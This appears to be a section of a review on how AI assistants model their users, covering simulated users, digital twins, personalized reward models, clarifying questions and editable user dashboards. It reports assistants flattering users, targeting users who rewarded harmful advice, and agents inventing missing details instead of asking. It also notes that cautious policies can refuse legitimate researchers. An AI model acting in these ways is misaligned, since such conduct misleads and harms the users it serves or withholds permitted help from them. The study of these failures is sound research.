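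The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 attempts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards likely text, but that can't be the full explanation. If 60% of authors say one thing and 40% another, a model minimizes its prediction error by reproducing the 60/40 split, not by always giving the majority's answer. Later training is a plausible cause, since all four models were tuned for chat and RLHF can turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity. Raising the randomness of GPT-4's output did not make its answers as varied in meaning as people's, because the text became gibberish first.

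Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, measured caricature, which they define as a portrayal that is recognizable and exaggerates what makes its subject distinctive. They had GPT-4 write comments as a persona on a topic, as a neutral "person" on the same topic, and as the persona with no topic. If s measures how far the wording leans towards the persona rather than the topic, then

exaggeration = (s(persona and topic) − s(topic only)) / (s(persona only) − s(topic only))

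A score of 0 means that the persona discusses computers as anyone would, and 1 means that the topic makes no difference to what the persona writes. Non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores in simulated forum posts, especially on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health. Narrower topics reduced the exaggeration. The measure compares GPT-4's output only with other GPT-4 output, so it doesn't show how real members of these groups would have written. It also misses some stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low, even though one of its posts was enthusiastic about a new vacuum cleaner.

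### Digital twins

A more detailed description might make a simulated person less stereotyped. A digital twin is a language model that is given a detailed record of a real person and predicts that person's answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared 1,784 of these people with their twins on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies.

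| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error, where error is measured as a fraction of the scale. The full record helped the twins rank people against each other but barely made their answers more accurate. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

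Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared such models with a very coarse rule that predicts each person will give the average answer of the other participants. The rule was more accurate in all four datasets they examined, including the one from Peng and colleagues. The rule needs human answers to the question, which someone using twins to avoid a survey wouldn't have. But the result shows that high accuracy can come from knowing the typical answer and almost nothing about the individual.

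People's inconsistency doesn't explain the failure. In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation around the average answer persisted. Most of this stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but cilantro less. The model captured about a tenth of these specific differences, while a person's own earlier answers captured 58%. Fine-tuning a model on human answers raised the typical spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but made it worse at predicting who would give which answer.

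### When the typical user picks the wrong policy

The loss of variety in simulated users can change which assistant looks best. Suppose that 40% of a group want a medium-length explanation of a tax rule, 30% want two sentences and 30% want every detail. A medium-length answer scores 10 with those who want it and 2 with the others, an average of 5.2. Asking first and then giving the preferred length scores 9 with everyone, because answering the question takes a little effort. Asking is therefore better for the group, but in the simulation every user wants the medium-length answer, so giving it without asking scores 10 and looks better.

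| Policy | Average value to simulated users | Average value to real users |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the medium answer | 10 | 5.2 |
| Ask first | 9 | 9 |

Training on the simulated users would teach the assistant not to ask, even though the simulation matches the average preference exactly. If a share e of users want something other than the medium answer, that answer is worth 10 − 8e on average, so asking is better once e exceeds 12.5%.

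A simulator with the right spread of preferences would select the better policy even if it assigned those preferences to the wrong people, as the fine-tuned twins often did. It is harder for the assistant to skip the question safely, because it would have to know what this particular user wants.

### Where simulated users are good enough

A simulator that inflates every agent's score by the same amount still ranks the agents correctly. Dou and colleagues offer the best evidence that simulated rankings can be useful. They collected 909 conversations in which people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents, then had GPT-4o simulate the users. Across 27 combinations of assistant and type of task, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Describing each user's habits and preferences raised these figures to 0.77 and 0.70.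 For maths, a description of how the person interacted worked better alone than with other details added.

These correlations are high enough to separate strong assistants from weak ones, but not to rank assistants of similar quality. When the researchers used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants, ten scored between 9.02 and 9.10 out of 10 for interaction on documents. The user descriptions also came from the human conversations that the simulation was meant to replace, so a developer without such conversations may get less reliable rankings.

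Average answers give weaker support for using the twins in place of people. The twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from surveying about ten people.

A simulator's rankings of assistants are least trustworthy when one of the assistants was trained on that simulator. In tests with Suh and colleagues' role-playing simulator, the assistant trained on it scored 20 points above the original, but people rated the two about equally. The τ-bench studies can't show how common such disagreements are, because each study had people use only one agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

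## Finer models, uncertainty and user control

However developers test an assistant, it eventually has to answer real people it knows little about. Researchers have tried four ways to improve on coarse user models. A system can record how much people disagree, or it can learn each person's preferences. It can ask a question or choose an answer that suits everyone who might be asking. It can also let users see and correct what it has inferred about them.

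### Predicting a spread of scores

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, which hides whether the raters agreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the simpler of two versions, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

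Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps 0 to 50%, 1 to 84% and 2 to 98%. Training adjusts μ and σ to fit the recorded choices. The other version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two groups with opposing views.

A divisive answer leaves a pattern in the votes, so nobody has to label the disagreement. Suppose 80% of raters value answer a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, while everyone values b at 6 and c at 3. Raters always prefer b to c, yet a beats both b and c 80% of the time. If a had one fixed quality, it should beat c more often than it beats b. The model can fit these votes by assigning a wide spread of values to a and narrow spreads to b and c.

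An ordinary reward model would rank answer a first. A cautious system, which compares answers by a score near the bottom of each answer's range, would choose answer b. No user would then get a value of 0, but the average value would fall from 8 to 6.

To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within an answer)

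A low r² means that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, explains much of the variation. One test used HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The simpler version gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined. The second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave a lower r² for the combined data, but the simpler version's 0.53 is hard to interpret without a comparison. A low value also doesn't show whether the cause is different people, different instructions or careless rating.

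They then compared cautious and ordinary scoring on the jailbreak prompts described earlier. The cautious score was the first percentile of each range.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, compared by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, compared cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
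| Evenly spaced scores, compared by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, compared cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting the spread made the reward model more vulnerable to jailbreaks until the researchers also made it cautious. Caution suits jailbreaks because a harmful answer is much worse than a dull one. On matters of taste, the same rule would favour bland answers, and a small group of raters who hated an answer could in effect veto it. The method also doesn't identify which group each user belongs to.

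### Learning each person's preferences

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, tried to identify what each user wants. One network, the encoder, reads a few comparisons that a user has made and turns them into a vector z. The reward model then scores each answer with z as an extra input:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ by this user) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z))))

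This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but with scores that can differ between users. The encoder produces a range of plausible vectors, and the system can choose the comparison that would narrow that range most. In simulated tasks such as steering through a maze to the user's preferred goal, this method needed about half as many comparisons to reach the same performance.

For language models, Poddar and colleagues simulated users, some of whom always preferred the more helpful answer and others the more honest one, and inferred each user's vector from two to eight comparisons. With GPT-2, a single reward model for all users predicted 50% of choices correctly, and the personalized model predicted 75%. With four types of user, the figures were 53% and 61%. They had removed comparisons on which all the types agreed, which left a single reward model little to learn. The test users also belonged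 to the same few types as the training users.

Variational preference learning can stop personalizing without any obvious sign of failure. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder sometimes produced nearly the same vector for everyone, and the reward model did not use it. They detected this by reversing all of a user's choices. A working encoder should then produce a very different vector, but the failed encoder's vector barely changed. With four simulated user types, the method failed in every setting they tried and predicted 57% of choices, the same as a single reward for all users. Training the encoder to give opposite users mirror-image vectors raised accuracy to about 62%. With two types, the gain was only about one point.

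Real users are harder to model. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built a benchmark from 854 users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and tested methods on users not seen in training. Their own method, SynthesizeMe, has a language model guess why a user preferred certain answers, keeps the explanations that help predict the user's other choices, and writes a persona from them. The table shows how many choices each method predicted correctly with an eight-billion-parameter model.

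| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, told nothing about the user | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| The same judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Single reward model for everyone | 68.3% | 64.3% |

The single reward model did best, although it didn't distinguish between users. It had the advantage of learning from the full datasets, while the personalized methods used a smaller, filtered part. But adding SynthesizeMe's personas to it changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error. Learning what people on a platform generally prefer improved accuracy more than using these methods to learn about individuals.

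The personas were only loosely tied to their users. Those written by the largest model matched what the user had said they wanted from an assistant 56% of the time, compared with 46–47% for personas of randomly chosen users. Past choices were still more useful than demographics. With the largest model, the judge predicted 57.8% of PRISM choices when shown examples of the user's earlier choices, and 53.9% when shown their demographics.

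More data from each user helps. SynthesizeMe's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each additional comparison, up to the 15 that Ryan and colleagues tested. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), the win rate of a method that questions one user at a time rose on one test set from 52% with no questions to 85% after five and 96% after about twenty. On another, it took 34 questions to reach 86%.

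Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight personalization methods on three datasets, two of them synthetic. Personalization helped most where users disagreed most. It hardly helped with summaries of Reddit posts, on which users largely agreed. For new simulated users, the best method needed 30 to 300 comparisons to approach the accuracy of reward models trained on far more data from each user. Ryan and colleagues excluded Chatbot Arena users with fewer than five comparisons from their benchmark, and the median remaining user had still made only seven.

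One simulated user in Dong and colleagues' study agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A single reward model failed for this user, a separate model trained only on the user's own choices worked well, and a method that shared information between users was only partly successful. Adapting a reward model to individuals in the two synthetic datasets also lowered its performance on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%.

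A newer benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the main difficulty is inferring what someone wants now from what they asked before. It pairs answers that meet a particular user's wishes with answers that deliberately ignore them. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72–76% of the time, depending on the topic. But it had no information about the user, and human raters had found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general, so its score partly reflects overall answer quality.

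Variational preference learning scored 58–67%, although the benchmark had only one question per user, which gave the method little data to use. Adding users' past questions to the input made general reward models less accurate. When Ma and colleagues used a second model to turn those questions into a list of likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the user's true list of wishes.

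### When to ask

Asking the user a question can replace a guess that would take dozens of comparisons to improve. In the example with answers A, B and C, the right choice between A and B was worth 10, the wrong one 0, and the safe answer C was worth 6. If the inconvenience of a question subtracts 1 and the reply settles the user's type, asking yields 9. This beats guessing if the guess is right less than 90% of the time. Asking also beats C as long as the inconvenience subtracts less than 4. If the user's reply is unreliable, asking yields 10q − 1, where q is the chance that the reply leads to the right choice, so asking beats C only if q is above 70%.

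Assistants have often failed to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. But when asked to answer the questions, no model requested clarification more than about 5% of the time. The models asked even less often when given relevant passages.

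These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the task encouraged a direct answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites two other tests that found similar behaviour in different settings. In one test, ten models asked too few questions, especially later in a conversation. In the other, agents invented missing details instead of asking for them.

Developers can train a model to ask better questions. The method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question by how much the reply helps:

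reward = log P(correct answer | with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | without it)

If the user's reply to a clarifying question raises the probability of the correct answer from 40% to 80%, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the reply leaves that probability unchanged, the reward is 0. This works when the training data contain the correct answer, as with a request for a company's losses that doesn't specify the year. It is harder to apply to a request for a gift idea. Also, the simulated user in training is given the hidden intention, but real people may not know what they want until they see some options.

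Asking clarifying questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, with an assistant that either answered immediately or first asked two questions. Each participant saw three replies, two of which broke a stated requirement. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones with mistakes. They were especially likely to accept a mistake about something the assistant had asked about. For example, an assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a smart lock themselves, follow their preference, and still miss their deadline.

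The replies after questions also fitted people's preferences better, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more suitable answer. In the A/B/C example, asking is worth 3 more than the safe answer. If an unnoticed mistake reduced a reply's value by 10, asking would lose that advantage once it raised the share of replies with unnoticed mistakes by 30 percentage points. Asking is therefore most clearly worthwhile when the user can easily check the result.

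### Answering for everyone who might be asking

Asking a question sometimes doesn't help, because a person with bad intentions can lie. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 suggests that Claude, which usually can't verify who is writing, should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message in that context and consider which way of responding would be best overall. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would use the answer to harm others. Other requests are acceptable even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit is large.

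In the notation used earlier, this amounts to choosing the answer y with the highest

Σ P(type of sender | message and context) × value of y for that type, including harm to others

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 senders would each gain 1 from an answer and one would use it to do harm h. Answering is best if h is below 999. A system that acted on its most likely guess would treat every sender as harmless and answer however large h was. Comparing the total gain with the harm also differs from a vote among raters, because it takes into account how much is at stake.

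This policy still needs a user model, but one that describes a population rather than an individual. If the assistant misjudges who sends a certain message, it will choose the wrong policy for everyone who sends it. Even if its estimate is correct, an unusual sender gets the answer that is best for the group. A researcher with a legitimate reason for a dangerous request may be refused, just as some adults get ChatGPT's teenage settings. The constitution sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, but it doesn't show how consistently Claude does so.

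### Letting users see and change the model

Users are often the best people to correct a guess the system has already made about them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned the probes described earlier into a dashboard beside the chat. It shows the most likely category for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. All four start as "unknown" and change as the conversation continues. Users can fix a trait at 0% or 100%, and the system then steers the model's activations and writes a new answer.

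Nineteen people, mostly students or researchers, used the system to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women. These figures are far below the near-perfect accuracy on role-played users, but even the mistakes could be informative. One man who kept getting suggestions for dresses could see that the system had classified him as a woman.

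The controls also exposed differences in the chatbot's answers that participants would otherwise have missed. When one participant lowered his socioeconomic status setting, the chatbot shortened the Maldives trip he had requested from ten days to eight. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another participant, a woman who also got better answers as a "man", said it made her sad that those settings did not match who she was. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its user model, but discovering stereotyped answers often reduced that trust.

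Participants strongly wanted to see the user model (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to have the controls (6.0), but five found it uncomfortable to see what the system had inferred, and seven worried about privacy. One pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low". Most participants were comfortable with technology, so the study is better evidence about how such a display could work than about whether the general public would use it.

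Later research suggests that these controls have limits. The decoders described earlier could add many more traits to a dashboard, but reading a trait accurately doesn't guarantee control over the reply. Holmov and colleagues found that inferred traits are linked, so a user who corrected their gender might unknowingly change the income the model infers. Neplenbroek and colleagues' steering results also suggest that a "don't assume" button would be harder to build than a "male" or "female" button.

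Editable memory is already widely used, and it is simpler because users can read and change sentences. But it covers only part of the user model. ChatGPT's summary page may be incomplete, and a system that keeps the original conversations could infer the same thing again after the user deletes it. Editing a profile also doesn't change the reward model, which was fitted to other people's choices, or stop the language model from making new guesses based on the user's wording.

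### What each remedy leaves unsolved

The four kinds of failure described at the start need different remedies. The table lists asking separately from answering for all plausible senders because the two remedies fail in different situations.

| Remedy | Wrong rule for inferring wants | Lost distinctions | Invented details | Ignored change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a spread of scores | Can reveal inconsistent ratings, but not a bias that all raters share | Shows that people disagree, but not who wants what | No help | No help |
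| Fit a reward to each person | Still assumes a rule for how people choose | Helps if the person has supplied enough choices | Can replace demographic guesses with evidence | Helps only if recent choices count more |
| Ask | Replaces some inferences with statements | Helps with the matter in question | Helps if the system asks before assuming | Finds out what the person wants now |
| Answer for all plausible senders | No help | Considers different types without identifying them | Avoids committing to one guess | No help |
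| Let users see and edit | Shows the result of an inference, but often not the rule | Helps with the traits on display | Helps if users notice the mistake | Lets users update old entries |

None of these approaches stops a system from changing what people want. Asking users comes closest, because a system can ask about their meta-preferences, but it could also influence their answers.

### When a finer model does harm

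More accurate information about users helps a system pursue its own objective, which may not be the user's. Suppose a company sells a course that is worth 100 to half of its customers and 60 to the other half. If it can't tell them apart, it earns most by charging everyone 60, and each customer in the first group gains 40. If its assistant can infer exactly what each person would pay, the company can charge that amount. It then earns an average of 80 per customer instead of 60, and no customer gains anything.

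Flattery and manipulation can also draw on detailed information about users. In earlier examples, matching profiles increased agreement with false claims, and clues about users let a chatbot target the few who rewarded harmful advice. Ryan and colleagues warn that a system that learns what each person most wants to hear could make sycophancy worse. Even an honest system has to collect more information about its users to serve them individually. SynthesizeMe's personas are written in plain language, which makes them easier for users to check than a vector but also easier for advertisers to exploit.

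These dangers are a reason to limit what a user model can influence, but keeping the model coarse is unreliable protection. A coarse model may prevent targeted flattery, but it also keeps information about grants from reaching the students who need it. Ryan and colleagues recommend combining personalized reward models with separate checks that enforce fixed principles. A check on factual accuracy, for example, could be run without the user's profile, so a false answer would not score higher for matching the user's beliefs. The profile could still influence the length, tone and choice of examples. Such a check would not protect the customers in the pricing example, because everything the assistant told them could be true.
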